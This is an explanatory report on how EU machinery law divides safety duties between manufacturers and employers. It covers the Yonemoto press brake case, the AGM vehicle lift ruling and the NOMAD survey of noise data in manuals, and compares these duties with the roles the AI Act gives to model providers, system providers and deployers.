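# Manufacturer and employer duties in EU machinery law, and what they suggest for general-purpose AI

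## Who must make a machine safe, and who must make its use safe

Under European Union law, two parties are responsible for the safety of a machine at work. The manufacturer, who designs and makes the machine or has it made, must deliver a safe product. The employer, who provides the machine to workers, must assess and control the risks of its use. This division dates from June 1989, when the Council, made up of national ministers, adopted two directives two days apart, one on workplaces and one on machines. A directive sets a result that every member state must achieve through its own law, so national statutes and regulations impose these duties on manufacturers and employers.

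The rules cover many kinds of equipment. A machine is, roughly, an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, driven by something other than human or animal effort. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a study for the revision of machinery law, lists as examples lawnmowers, 3D printers, powered hand tools, robots and construction machinery.

The AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024, similarly divides duties among the companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the companies that build systems on those models, and the organisations that use the systems. Parts of the Act do not apply yet, and there is little experience of how the division works. Machinery law has more than three decades of experience behind it, including cases in which neither the manufacturer nor the employer dealt with a hazard. What those cases suggest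 about AI depends on what each party had to do.

### The manufacturer's duties

The product law in force is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), usually called the Machinery Directive. It is a revised version of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/392/EEC* (1989), and Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace it on 20 January 2027.

The Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) defines a manufacturer as anyone who designs or makes a machine and is responsible for its conformity with the directive, whether the machine is for sale under their own name or for their own use. A company that builds a machine for its own factory is therefore both manufacturer and employer. If nobody fits the definition, whoever places the machine on the EU market or first puts it into service is treated as the manufacturer.

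The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment. Suppose a company is designing a dough mixer for bakeries. It must determine the machine's limits, meaning the range of uses it will design for. It then identifies the hazards, which are potential sources of injury, such as the arm that turns in the bowl. For each hazard, it estimates the risk, a combination of how bad an injury could be and how likely it is. If the risk needs reducing, the company changes the design and assesses it again.

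The company must design for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The Directive defines intended use as use that follows the instructions, so if the duty stopped there, the company could shrink its responsibility by writing narrow instructions, such as to keep hands out of the bowl and never lift the cover. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that goes against the instructions but may result from what the European Parliament and Council call "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a baker who reaches in to scrape dough off the turning arm is breaking the instructions, but anyone who has worked in a bakery could have predicted it. The design must prevent abnormal use that would create a risk, and where appropriate the instructions must warn against wrong uses that experience has shown might occur.

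The main articles of the 1989 directive allowed a machine onto the market if it endangered nobody when properly installed and maintained and used for its intended purpose. The 2006 version also covers use under conditions "which can reasonably be foreseen".

For a risk that needs reducing, Annex I of the Machinery Directive fixes the order in which the manufacturer must act:

1. Remove the hazard, or reduce the risk as far as possible, through the design itself.
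2. Against the risks that design cannot remove, add protection, such as a guard (a physical barrier) or a device that stops the machine when someone comes too close.
3. Inform users of the residual risk, which is whatever the protection leaves over, and specify any training or protective equipment they need.

The company must take these steps in order. For the mixer, the first step might be to shape the arm so that fingers cannot catch between it and the bowl. The second would be a hinged cover that cuts the motor when opened. The third might be a notice that emptying a sack releases some flour dust and that whoever does it needs a mask. If the cover would keep hands away from the arm, a warning sticker alone does not satisfy the law. Only the third step gives the employer work to do, so the order keeps the employer's share small.

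Annex I also contains the essential requirements, the health and safety results that a machine must achieve. Moving parts must either not cause accidents through contact or have guards or protective devices. The machine must not start unexpectedly. Foreseeable human error during operation must not lead to a hazardous situation. An emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

These requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet one of the objectives, the machine need only come as close as possible. The European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024), which is not legally binding but is the standard commentary for authorities and companies, counts economic cost as part of the state of the art. So a manufacturer can comply fully and still sell a machine with a real residual risk if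 nobody yet knows an affordable way to reduce it.

The requirements also do not specify engineering details, such as how small a gap must be to keep fingers out or how quickly an arm must stop. Harmonised standards supply these details. Private European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the Official Journal. Some standards set out principles for all machines, some cover particular safety features or devices, and others cover a single type of machine. The Commission's Impact Assessment counted 1,112 standards on the list for machinery, of which 782 would still apply after 2022.

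These standards are voluntary. If a manufacturer follows one, the machine gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat it as meeting the requirements that the standard covers. Manufacturers who prefer another solution must prove compliance some other way.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers, and the Commission warns manufacturers in its Guide that some standards do not cover every requirement relevant to a machine. A standard can also be too lax about a hazard. Every manufacturer who follows it may then build in the same weakness, and authorities start from the presumption that all those machines comply. Under the Directive, a member state or the Commission can formally challenge a faulty standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw its reference in the Official Journal.

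Before selling the mixer, the company must have a technical file available, supply instructions, draw up a declaration of conformity and fix the CE marking to the machine. By applying the marking, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the EU rules and takes responsibility for that statement. For most machines, the manufacturer does the checks itself, so the marking does not mean that a test laboratory has approved the machine. An independent assessor, called a notified body, has a role only for listed categories, such as certain presses and woodworking machines. Even for these, a manufacturer can do without one by fully following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

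Member states must nevertheless regard a machine with the CE marking and the declaration of conformity as compliant. Most outside checks happen once machines are on the market, where public bodies called market surveillance authorities inspect products and can restrict or withdraw them.

### The employer's duties

Employers have a much broader duty. Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), known as the Framework Directive, they must ensure the safety and health of their workers "in every aspect related to the work". An employer who hires an outside safety consultant remains responsible, and workers' own duties to take care do not reduce that responsibility. Member states may make an exception for events that were unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control. The text does not limit the duty to hazards that the employer created, so employers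 must protect workers from a dangerous machine even when the manufacturer is at fault.

The Framework Directive contains nine general principles of prevention. Employers must avoid risks, evaluate the risks they cannot avoid, and combat risks at source. They must adapt the work to the individual, including the choice of equipment and the pace of work, and adapt to technical progress. They must replace what is dangerous with something less dangerous, and plan prevention as a coherent whole that covers technology, the organisation of work and working conditions. They must prioritise protection for everyone in an area over protection for one person, and give workers appropriate instructions.

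The employer's principles resemble a longer version of the manufacturer's three steps, since they open with avoiding risk and close with giving instructions. But the Machinery Directive obliges manufacturers to apply its steps "in the order given", and the Council attached no such words to the employer's principles. The clearest ranking among them puts collective protection, such as a guard rail, ahead of individual protection, such as a harness. An employer therefore has more room than a manufacturer to argue that instructions were enough.

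The employer must also have an assessment of the risks at work, and must consult workers or their representatives when planning new technology. Workers must receive training when they are recruited, when they change jobs and whenever new equipment arrives. The training must take place during working hours and at no cost to them.

Many workplaces have more than one employer. A bakery may have a cleaning contractor in at night and a technician from a service company in the morning. Employers who share a workplace must cooperate on safety, coordinate their protective measures, and inform one another and their workers of the risks. The bakery must also make sure that the outside workers have actually received suitable instructions. These duties apply between employers on the same site, so they do not by themselves involve the mixer's manufacturer, the party that knows the machine best, unless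 its own staff are working there.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009), the Work Equipment Directive, applies these general duties to machines and tools. It is a codified version of a directive from November 1989. It defines "use" broadly to include repairing, modifying, transporting and cleaning the equipment as well as running it.

An employer choosing a machine must consider the conditions and hazards already in the workplace as well as the hazards the machine will add. If the machine's safety depends on how it is installed, a competent person must inspect it before first use and again after any move to a new site. Equipment that deteriorates in a way that could become dangerous needs periodic inspections, plus a special inspection after an event that may have made it unsafe, such as an accident, a modification or a long period out of use. Workers who use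 the equipment must receive adequate training, and those who repair or service it must be trained specifically for that work. Written instructions must be understandable to the people concerned and cover foreseeable abnormal situations as well as normal conditions of use.

Equipment that an employer first provides to workers after 31 December 1992 must comply with whatever EU product law applies to it, which for a new machine means machinery law. Many machines already in factories predated any such law, so the Work Equipment Directive has an annex of minimum requirements for them. Employers had four years, until the end of 1996, to bring their existing equipment up to these requirements. Further requirements for certain types of equipment, including fork-lift trucks and other mobile equipment, had a deadline in December 2002. The minimum requirements include a control that stops the equipment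 completely and safely, guards where contact with moving parts could cause an accident, and a means of cutting off all energy sources. They do not necessarily involve the same measures as the essential requirements for new machines.

Two dough mixers in the same bakery can therefore fall under different rules. One from 1985 has to meet the minimum requirements, while one from 2015 has to keep meeting the essential requirements that applied when it was new. The Commission's Guide adds that the newer mixer need not be kept in "as new" condition, since machines wear, but must be maintained well enough to remain compliant. Neither rule obliges the bakery to bring an old mixer up to current product law. Any pressure to do that comes from the Framework Directive's principle of adapting to technical progress, and the directive does not specify how much an employer must spend to follow it.

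### Why there are two laws

The practice of binding both suppliers and employers is older than the EU rules. In 1963 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 119, the *Convention concerning the guarding of machinery*. It set out to prohibit the sale, hire and use of machines that lacked adequate guards. The ban on sale and hire bound those who supplied the machines, and the ban on use bound employers. Employers also had to tell workers about the national rules on guarding and instruct them about the dangers. A state that joined could suspend the ban on use for up to three years, presumably so that employers had time to fit guards to machines they already owned.

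The ILO could put both sets of duties into a single treaty. The European Community used separate laws based on different powers in its founding Treaty.

Machinery law rests on the internal market article, which was Article 100a in 1989 and is now Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that goods can move freely. In the preamble to the 1989 directive, the Council observed that the member states had very different rules on preventing accidents. These differences obstructed trade without necessarily making machines safer in one country than in another. If one country could insist on an extra guard, a manufacturer would have to build a special model for that country. The Machinery Directive therefore sets the maximum that states may require of a machine as well as the minimum. Member states may not add product requirements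 of their own or hinder the sale of a machine that complies with the directive, which the Commission calls "total harmonisation".

Worker protection law rests on the social policy article, formerly Article 118a and now Article 153, which provides for minimum requirements. States may be stricter than the directives but not more lenient, as OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, explains. According to the preamble to the Framework Directive, differing national rules may "allow competition at the expense of safety and health". Minimum requirements are enough to address that concern, and free trade in machines does not require bakeries in every country to train their staff to the same standard.

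Article 15 of the Machinery Directive lets a state regulate how people install and use machines, as long as its rules do not force anyone to modify a machine that complies with the Directive. The Commission's examples of permitted rules include a minimum age for using certain machines, limits on mowing lawns at the weekend, and rules on where cranes may stand in a city. A state could bar anyone under eighteen from running a dough mixer, but it could not require every new dough mixer to have a second cover.

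If inspectors or users find that a CE-marked mixer is dangerous, they should report it to the market surveillance authority and protect the people who work with it in the meantime. The state can then take the model off the market, but it must tell the Commission whether the mixer is dangerous because the manufacturer failed to meet a requirement, because the manufacturer misapplied a standard, or because the standard itself is flawed. The Commission then decides whether the withdrawal was justified.

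A country can tighten its own rules on use if its employers are careless, but it cannot act alone to strengthen design rules that are too weak for a whole class of machines. It has to persuade the Commission, and until then the burden falls on employers, who did not design the machine and often cannot change it. The Commission's Impact Assessment describes the two bodies of law as complementary, with machinery law imposing obligations on manufacturers and none on users. That is accurate, but in practice the two complement each other only as long as manufacturers and employers each do what the other relies on them to do.

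### One machine from design to shop floor

The dough mixer shows how much counting on each other there is.

While designing the mixer, the manufacturer has to predict how bakers will load the bowl, what they will do when the dough sticks, and who will clean it. Bakeries know these things, but none has bought this mixer yet, so the manufacturer has to guess. Standards are one formal way to pass on such knowledge. The European Parliament and Council require member states to give employers' organisations and trade unions some influence over how standards bodies prepare them, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone from a bakery takes part.

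When it buys a mixer, the bakery in turn depends on the manufacturer. It may provide its workers only with machines that comply with product law, but it can hardly examine a control circuit or repeat the risk assessment. It therefore relies on the CE marking and the declaration, which for a dough mixer are based on the manufacturer's own checks. As the employer, the bakery must still judge whether the mixer suits its cramped back room and its particular staff, because the marking and the declaration don't cover that.

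If the mixer could tip over unless it is anchored, the manufacturer must build in a suitable means of anchorage and indicate it in the instructions. The bakery learns from the instructions that it must bolt the mixer down when it installs it, and the manufacturer relies on the bakery to do so.

The most important handover concerns residual risk. The bakery needs the manufacturer's information for its own risk assessment, and the Commission calls the manufacturer's instructions "an essential tool" for employers in meeting their duties. If the manual leaves out flour dust, the bakery may not think of it. The manufacturer, in turn, relies on the bakery to act on the manual by providing masks and training for the people who empty the sacks.

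In daily use, the manufacturer relies on the bakery to keep the hinged cover working. The bakery relies on its bakers, and the Framework Directive forbids them to disconnect or remove safety devices arbitrarily. The manufacturer must state in the manual what inspections and maintenance the mixer needs for safety and how often, and where appropriate which parts wear and when to replace them. The bakery must follow those instructions. If the bakery alters the mixer, it must keep the altered machine in conformity. If the alteration is so substantial that the law treats the result as a new machine, the bakery becomes its manufacturer and needs a new conformity assessment.

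Suppose the cover fails to prevent an accident and a baker is off work for a month. The bakery must record the accident, because the absence is longer than three working days, and must report accidents to the authorities as national law prescribes. The manufacturer's instructions are supposed to warn of misuse that "experience has shown" might occur, but it is the bakery that has this experience. The manufacturer will learn some of it through complaints, service visits or an authority's inquiries, but neither the Framework Directive nor the Work Equipment Directive obliges the bakery to pass it on.

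### The three roles in the AI Act

The AI Act covers both sets of duties in one law. It also borrows features of product law, including harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity, though most of the standards do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by then, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

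*Article 3* of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Act uses "provider" for two roles, which this report calls model provider and system provider. A model provider is a company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A system provider is a company that does the same with an AI system, or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Their duties depend largely on the kind of model or system and on its use.

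The system provider is most like the manufacturer, since it is responsible for a finished product under its own name. A company that builds a system only for its own use can be both system provider and deployer, as a factory that builds its own machine can be both manufacturer and employer.

The model provider is harder to match to a role in machinery law. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the model and the system can come from different companies, with obligations at both levels. The Act calls a system provider that builds a model into its product a "downstream provider", and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in its table of definitions that the term applies whether the model is the company's own or someone else's. The nearest role to the model provider's in machinery law is the supplier of partly completed machinery, an assembly that is almost a machine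 but cannot by itself perform a specific application. The Machinery Directive gives a drive system as an example. Both companies supply something that another company turns into a finished product. But the likeness is loose. A drive system has no specific application because the rest of the machine is missing, whereas a general-purpose model may be complete and already able to do many things, most of which its provider will never hear about.

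The deployer is roughly comparable to the employer, because both put the product to use and see what happens. But the law defines an employer by its employment relationship with the workers it must protect, and a deployer may have no such relationship with the people a system affects, who could be job applicants, customers or patients.

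## The press brake accident in Finland and the Yonemoto judgment

A press brake bends sheet metal by squeezing it between an upper and a lower blade. In 1995 the Finnish company Peltitarvike Oy bought one from the importer Ama-Prom Oy, whose managing director was Syuichi Yonemoto. Amada Europe had made the hydraulic press in France. It had the CE marking and a declaration of conformity, and an independent body had certified its type. In November 1998 the press severed eight of a worker's fingers.

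The Finnish courts convicted Yonemoto, among others. He appealed, arguing that an importer may rely on the CE marking. The Finnish Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how far a country may require an importer to check a machine that a manufacturer in another member state has already declared safe.

### The accident

The Helsinki District Court found the following facts, as set out in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 8 September 2005* (2005).

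On 17 November 1998 a worker at Peltitarvike was helping his foreman change the blades, a job that came up almost every day. The foreman pressed the emergency stop to cut the power, but it cut only the voltage to the control circuit. The main current stayed on and the hydraulic pump kept running. The worker accidentally touched the foot pedal while his hands were between the blades, and the press closed at speed.

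The judgment does not explain why the pedal still worked, but the button may have been the reason. It was stiff, and its contacts opened after less than a millimetre of travel, but it locked only when pushed several millimetres further. Someone could have pressed it far enough to stop the machine without locking it, and the control voltage might then have come back when they let go. This is only a guess, but it fits the findings.

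Several of the District Court's findings concern the design. Besides the faults in the emergency stop, the court found that the press could run at full speed from the pedal when its key-operated selector was in the second position. The only device for preventing hand injuries was a two-hand control, which keeps an operator's hands away from the blades by requiring both on the controls. An operator using the pedal did not have that protection.

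The instructions were also not entirely in Finnish, their drawing of the control panel did not match the actual panel, and the District Court considered them too cursory for anyone to use the machine safely.

The remaining findings are that Peltitarvike's staff regularly ran the press from the pedal at high speed with the machine open, generally didn't use the two-hand control, and used the emergency stop for blade changes, for which it was not intended. The safe method was to cut off the current or select a slow mode with the key. The judgment gives no reason for these habits, though workers commonly bypass a safe method that slows them down.

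It took failings on both sides to cause the injury. The foreman's shortcut would probably have done no harm if the emergency stop had shut down the pump and locked reliably, and the faulty button would not have mattered if he had cut off the main current. Better instructions might also have prevented the accident, but only if he had read and followed them.

The annex to the directive then in force already obliged manufacturers to consider uses that "could reasonably be expected", so it is too simple to say that Amada designed the press for proper use and Peltitarvike used it improperly. Every press brake needs its blades changed, and a designer could have predicted that somebody doing this would push a large button that appeared to stop the machine.

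### Whom the Finnish courts held liable

Article 40 of the Finnish Law on safety at work placed the same duties on manufacturers, importers, sellers and anyone who brought a machine into use. Each had to ensure that the machine created no risk of accident when used for its intended purpose, that its design and manufacture followed the rules, and that it had the necessary safety devices. The machine also had to come with suitable instructions. It was a crime to break these rules, even through negligence, and whoever broke them was also liable for damages.

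The District Court fined Yonemoto 30 daily units, whose value in Finland depends on the offender's income, and ordered him to pay the worker €26,953.80. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, raised the fine to 50 units and reduced the compensation to €21,908.16. The District Court also convicted Peltitarvike's representative and the foreman of breaching the same law and negligently causing injury, and ordered both to pay compensation. The judgment gives no figures for these two.

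The judgment mentions no conviction of anyone from Amada Europe and no proceedings against the body that certified the press. The employer's side was therefore held responsible for the working methods, and a reseller who had not designed the press was held responsible for its design defects.

Both Finnish courts reasoned that an importer must ensure that a machine's design and manufacture follow the rules, and that the CE marking and the manufacturer's written guarantee were not enough. Yonemoto replied that Finland could not require him to arrange new checks on a machine that another EU country had already type-approved. He argued that an importer only had to make sure that the approval, the marking, the declaration and the instructions existed.

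### What the type examination covered

Directive 98/37, which codified the 1989 machinery directive in 1998, listed press brakes among higher-risk machines. No harmonised standard for hydraulic press brakes existed until September 2001, so Amada had to submit its design for an EC type-examination.

In this procedure, the manufacturer gives a notified body a technical file and one machine that represents the planned production. If the notified body finds that this example satisfies the directive, it issues a certificate. The manufacturer then declares, for each machine it builds, that the machine matches the example. The French body AIF/S issued the certificate for Amada's type in November 1994. Amada's declaration also listed seven European standards, including EN 418 on emergency stops.

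The notified body examines one example, and the buyer relies on the manufacturer's assurance that the other machines are the same. The dangerous press at Peltitarvike therefore has two possible explanations. AIF/S may have passed a type with a bad emergency stop, or the machine that Amada delivered may have differed from the one AIF/S examined. The Court of Justice did not decide between them and noted only that the press was dangerous in several respects despite its marking and declaration.

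A type examination does not cover the customer's working habits either. A notified body can check whether the design accounts for predictable shortcuts, but it cannot know that one workshop will use the pedal all day and the emergency stop at every blade change.

### The ruling

On 8 September 2005 the Court of Justice largely agreed with Yonemoto. It held that a member state may not require someone who imports a machine from another member state to ensure that it meets the essential requirements, if the machine has a CE mark and comes with its declaration.

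The Court began with the structure of the directive. Manufacturers generally have sole responsibility for certifying conformity, even when a notified body takes part. If a non-compliant machine has a CE marking, the authorities must act against whoever affixed it, which means the manufacturer. Allowing others to be held responsible for conformity as well would not fit this scheme.

The Court then reasoned that making importers, as well as manufacturers, responsible for conformity would hinder the free movement of goods, because importers would have to repeat the manufacturer's assessment or risk prosecution.

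A member state may still give importers more limited duties. Before delivery, it can require them to check that the machine has its CE marking and other required markings, such as the manufacturer's name and information essential for safe use. It can also require them to supply translations of the declaration and instructions. After an accident, it can require them to give the authorities information and help with measures such as withdrawing the machine from the market. But this duty to cooperate must not amount to a duty to verify conformity, and the state's demands must be proportionate.

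The Court also allowed criminal penalties for breaches of these duties, provided that the penalties are effective, proportionate and deterrent, and comparable to those for similar breaches of national law.

The Court of Justice left the Finnish Supreme Court to decide Yonemoto's case. The lower courts' main ground, that he should have ensured the machine's conformity, was incompatible with the ruling. The ruling did allow Finland to require an importer to provide a full translation of the instructions, but even a complete Finnish manual would have contained a drawing of the wrong control panel.

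### Who was left to catch the defect

Good arguments support the Court's position. An importer is usually a trading company that does not have the technical file and may employ nobody who can read a control circuit. If importers in every country had to repeat the assessment, the national barriers that the directive had removed would return in another form. Ama-Prom also might not have found anything that a specialised body had missed.

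The Court's argument is weaker on safety. The directive aimed both to allow free movement and to protect health and safety, but in this part of its reasoning the Court weighed only free movement. It also treated all conformity checks alike, regardless of cost. Testing the strength of a frame is expensive, but a seller could have pressed the emergency stop and heard that the pump was still running, or compared the drawing with the control panel. The ruling prevents a state from turning even simple checks like these into a general duty to ensure conformity.

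After the type examination failed to prevent the problem, Amada was still responsible for the press, but it had already declared the machine compliant. The Finnish authorities could order a withdrawal, but only after learning of the danger. ETUI-REHS's *Market surveillance*, a note that the trade unions' research institute wrote before the ruling, called official checks on machines piecemeal and said that much CE-marked equipment had safety failings. The institute was campaigning for stronger surveillance, but the press brake is at least one example of such equipment.

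The third party was Peltitarvike, whose staff changed the blades almost daily for about three years, presumably hundreds of times. The pump kept running whenever they used the emergency stop for the job. They had more chances than anyone else to notice the hazard but the least help in understanding it, because the manual was partly in a foreign language and showed a different panel.

A 2008 Finnish decree now requires employers to identify the hazards of their machines and to write additional instructions where the supplied ones are missing or inadequate, according to training material from the Finnish industrial union Teollisuusliitto (2024). For the press brake, the employer would have had to write instructions for changing the blades. Those instructions would not have repaired the button, and an employer can only write instructions about hazards it has recognised.

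### A public warning about vehicle lifts

If neither the importer nor the employer finds a defect, much depends on the authorities. A second Finnish case limited what they could say. It concerned garage lifts made by the Italian company A.G.M.-COS.MET (AGM). The lifts were also on the directive's list of higher-risk machines, and a notified body had certified them.

In 2000 the safety lock on one AGM model gave way under a camper van, according to Agence Europe's *Finland can be held responsible for damages to a company caused by* (2007). Nobody was hurt. Later tests found similar weaknesses in another model under unusual strain, for example when a vehicle faced the opposite way to what AGM recommended.

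The Court of Justice recounts the rest of the story in *A.G.M* (2007). In May 2000 a district safety office told the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health that it had found a bending arm and a weak lock on one of the lifts. Tarmo Lehtinen, an expert at the ministry, believed that the harmonised standard required a lift to bear its maximum load whichever way the vehicle faced. In November he asked the ministry to restrict or even ban the lifts.

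By December AGM had proposed a better lock, which passed a test in Finland. Officials and the importer agreed that the ministry's decision would not be public and that the importer would inform users in due course. One of Lehtinen's colleagues proposed a ban on new lifts, but the head of the department refused because he thought the evidence was too weak.

Lehtinen appeared on national television news on 17 January 2001, with his immediate superior's permission. He said that the lifts could put people working under them in immediate danger and that the notified body had misread the rules. On the same programme, the importer's representative admitted that the lock had been defective but denied any other problem. The ministry took Lehtinen off the case a month later. In June the ministry decided to take no measures, because AGM had corrected its new lifts and the importer was correcting those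 already in use.

AGM sued both Finland and Lehtinen for lost sales. Finland argued that Lehtinen had deliberately contradicted the ministry's position and that the ministry had made this clear to the public, according to the summary Kokott (2005) gave the Court as its Advocate General, or independent adviser, in *A.G.M.-COS.MET Srl v Suomen valtio and Tarmo Lehtinen*.

In April 2007 the Court of Justice ruled that an official's statements count as the state's if the audience could reasonably suppose he was speaking with the authority of his office. The Finnish court had to decide whether this was so, and could consider, for instance, whether he used official paper or gave interviews on the ministry's premises, whether he said his views were personal, and how quickly the ministry corrected any false impression.

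If the statements were attributable to the state, Finland had broken the rule against impeding the sale of compliant machines. The lifts had the CE marking, and the ministry had never formally established a danger, ordered a withdrawal or notified the Commission. Without those steps, Finland could not justify the statements on health grounds. Nor could it rely on its official's freedom of expression. The breach would be serious enough for AGM to claim damages if the Finnish court found that the statements had caused its losses. EU law allowed, but did not require, Lehtinen to be held personally liable as well.

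The referring court asked whether the lifts met the standard, but the Court considered it unnecessary to answer. A state could therefore owe damages for a warning even if no court had first found the warning wrong.

Laurent Vogel, a researcher at the trade unions' institute, told Agence Europe that the presumption of conformity was becoming a kind of guarantee for manufacturers acting in bad faith. He feared that authorities would stop warning of real dangers where a formal ban was unsuitable. The accusation of bad faith seems unfair to AGM, which redesigned its lock, but his concern about warnings is harder to dismiss. The ministry reached a decision thirteen months after the first report. During that time, mechanics worked under lifts with a lock that the importer admitted had been defective, and an official who warned them exposed the state to a claim.

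The ruling is partly sensible, because a manufacturer can lose much of its market after one television interview, and the formal procedure at least obliges the state to give reasons. The difficult period is before an authority has established a danger, when it has test results and a suspicion but has not yet made a decision.

Officials may have more freedom when they speak for themselves. Bailleux points out in *Les droits de l'homme face à la libre circulation* that Kokott would have let Finland tolerate the effects on trade if Lehtinen's warnings were purely personal, since he was drawing on his expertise to protect health. The Court did not address that possibility. An official who wants to be safe must therefore make it plain that the ministry does not share the warning, which gives workplaces less reason to act on it.

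### Importers and distributors since the ruling

Yonemoto concerned trade between member states, and the Court expressly left aside machines from outside the EU. Some in the trade read the ruling more broadly. Healthcare in Europe's *Dealers are not reponsible for faulty CE marked products* (2006) welcomed it as support for dealers in medical devices, and added that companies importing from non-EU countries count as manufacturers.

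Later product law took a middle course. *Vastuullinen vaatimustenmukaisuuden arviointi* (Taipalus, 2022), a Finnish thesis on importers' risks, explains that an importer is now a company that brings a product from outside the EU onto the EU market. The importer must make sure that the conformity assessment has taken place, the manufacturer has prepared the technical documentation and the product has a CE marking if it needs one. It must also give the authorities the documents on request. An importer that sells the product under its own brand or alters it takes on the manufacturer's duties.

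Ama-Prom bought from a French manufacturer, so in today's terms it would be a distributor. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, gives distributors duties close to those the Court permitted in 2005. They must check for the CE marking, the declaration and instructions in the right language, cooperate with the authorities, and hold back a machine if they have reason to believe it does not comply.

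That last duty prevents a distributor from relying on the marking after noticing a fault, but does not require it to repeat the manufacturer's assessment. If Ama-Prom had compared the press with its manual, the wrong drawing of the control panel might have given it reason to doubt the marking. Somebody would have had to try the emergency stop button to discover that it was faulty.

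## Noise figures missing from machine manuals

At Peltitarvike, anyone who listened for the pump could have discovered that the emergency stop was faulty. But a worker can't tell by listening whether eight hours a day beside a loud machine will damage their hearing. Somebody has to measure the noise, and EU law gives that job first to the manufacturer.

The Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to reduce noise to the lowest level that technical progress and the available methods allow, though it sets no noise limit. They must state the remaining noise level in the manual, and repeat the figures in any sales literature that describes the machine's performance so that buyers can see them before they pay.

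Employers need these figures for two duties under Directive 2003/10/EC, on noise at work. They must consider equipment that emits as little noise as the work allows, and they must give "particular attention" to manufacturers' noise information in their required risk assessments. They depend on another company for these figures, much as a business that builds on a general-purpose AI model depends on the model provider's documentation.

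### Emission and exposure

Emission is the noise a machine gives off under set test conditions, while exposure is the noise that reaches a worker's ears over a working day. The manufacturer can state only the emission, because it does not know how large the room is, what else is running there or how long anyone will stand beside the machine.

A manual may contain two main emission figures, both in dB(A), or decibels weighted to reflect human hearing. NOMAD's *Buy Quiet* (2024), a leaflet for buyers by a group of national authorities, explains that the emission sound pressure level describes the noise at the operator's position from this machine alone, without reflections from the room. The manufacturer must give this figure if it exceeds 70 dB(A), and must otherwise state that it does not. The sound power level describes the total noise the machine emits in all directions. The manufacturer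 must give it if the emission sound pressure level exceeds 80 dB(A), and for many outdoor machines regardless of that level.

Sound power level and sound pressure level are easy to confuse. In *Quality of noise emission data*, Heisterkamp, Arendt and Büdding tested a lawnmower with a sound power level of 96 dB(A) on its label and a sound pressure level of 84.5 dB(A) in its manual. Their measurements were consistent with both figures.

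Heisterkamp's *Noise emission data as a prerequisite for Buy Quiet* gives the action values for daily noise exposure as 80 and 85 dB(A), averaged over eight hours. Employers must make hearing protection available above the lower value, and workers must wear it at the upper value.

Suppose a workshop has two machines, each with a declared level of 83 dB(A) at the operator's position, and each measures exactly that. One worker runs both from a spot where each contributes its full 83. Decibels are logarithmic, so the levels do not simply add up:

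10 × log₁₀(10^8.3 + 10^8.3) ≈ 86 dB(A)

Doubling the sound energy adds about 3 decibels. If reflections from the walls add another 2, the noise level where the worker stands is 88 dB(A), which is also the worker's exposure over an eight-hour shift. If the worker spends four hours there and the rest of the day somewhere quiet, the exposure falls by 10 × log₁₀(8/4), or about 3 decibels, to 85 dB(A).

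Neither manufacturer has misstated anything. In a room without reflections, the worker's noise exposure would have stayed below the upper action value with either machine alone, but with both it reaches that value even in half a shift. Only the employer can calculate the combined exposure, and it cannot do so before buying if one of the manuals has no noise figure. It can measure the noise once the machine is installed, but by then it has lost the chance to choose a quieter one.

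### What 1,530 manuals contained

Between 2008 and 2012, authorities and research institutes from 14 states in the EU and the European Free Trade Association ran the NOMAD (Noise Machinery Directive) project to check how often manufacturers supplied this information. *The “NOMAD” Project* (Châtillon and Szyszko, 2013) describes how they collected manuals from manufacturers, importers, users and existing databases, for machines first sold from 2000 onwards. They obtained 1,530 usable manuals from about 800 manufacturers, covering 40 families of machines.

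The reviewers graded each manual from A (correct) to D (very poor). A manual with gaps could still pass with a B if the omissions did not put the user at too much risk. Even so, 80% of the manuals failed the legal requirements.

Noise was missing entirely from 12% of the manuals, and another 27% mentioned it but gave none of the required figures. Roughly four in ten gave figures but still failed. The usual problem was that a reader could not trace the figures to a measurement method or to the machine's operating conditions, as in 75% of the manuals with figures. Without those details, a buyer cannot tell whether a saw was cutting or idling during the test, or compare its noise fairly with that of a competitor's saw.

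The reviewers found the figures not credible in 64% of the failing manuals where they could assess this, either for the stated test or as a warning of the noise in real use. About half of the failing manuals they checked for residual risks left those risks out. Nearly a third of the failing manuals with figures used the wrong terms. If a manual calls an emission figure "sound exposure", the employer may skip the calculation above. Most failing manuals had several faults.

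The involvement of a notified body made almost no difference to the noise information in manuals. Manuals for the higher-risk machines on the directive's list, which such a body is more likely to have examined, were hardly better than the rest. One reason may be that some notified bodies know little or nothing about noise, as Bengtsson Ryberg, Brereton and colleagues gathered from talking to the bodies' associations (*NOMAD Phase 2 Report*, 2020).

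The survey was not a random sample, because some countries picked particular types of machine and others took whatever they could get. Some of the manuals dated from before the 2006 directive, which added requirements. These are reasons for some caution about the exact percentage, but neither explains why so many manuals had no figures at all.

### Wrong figures and good ones

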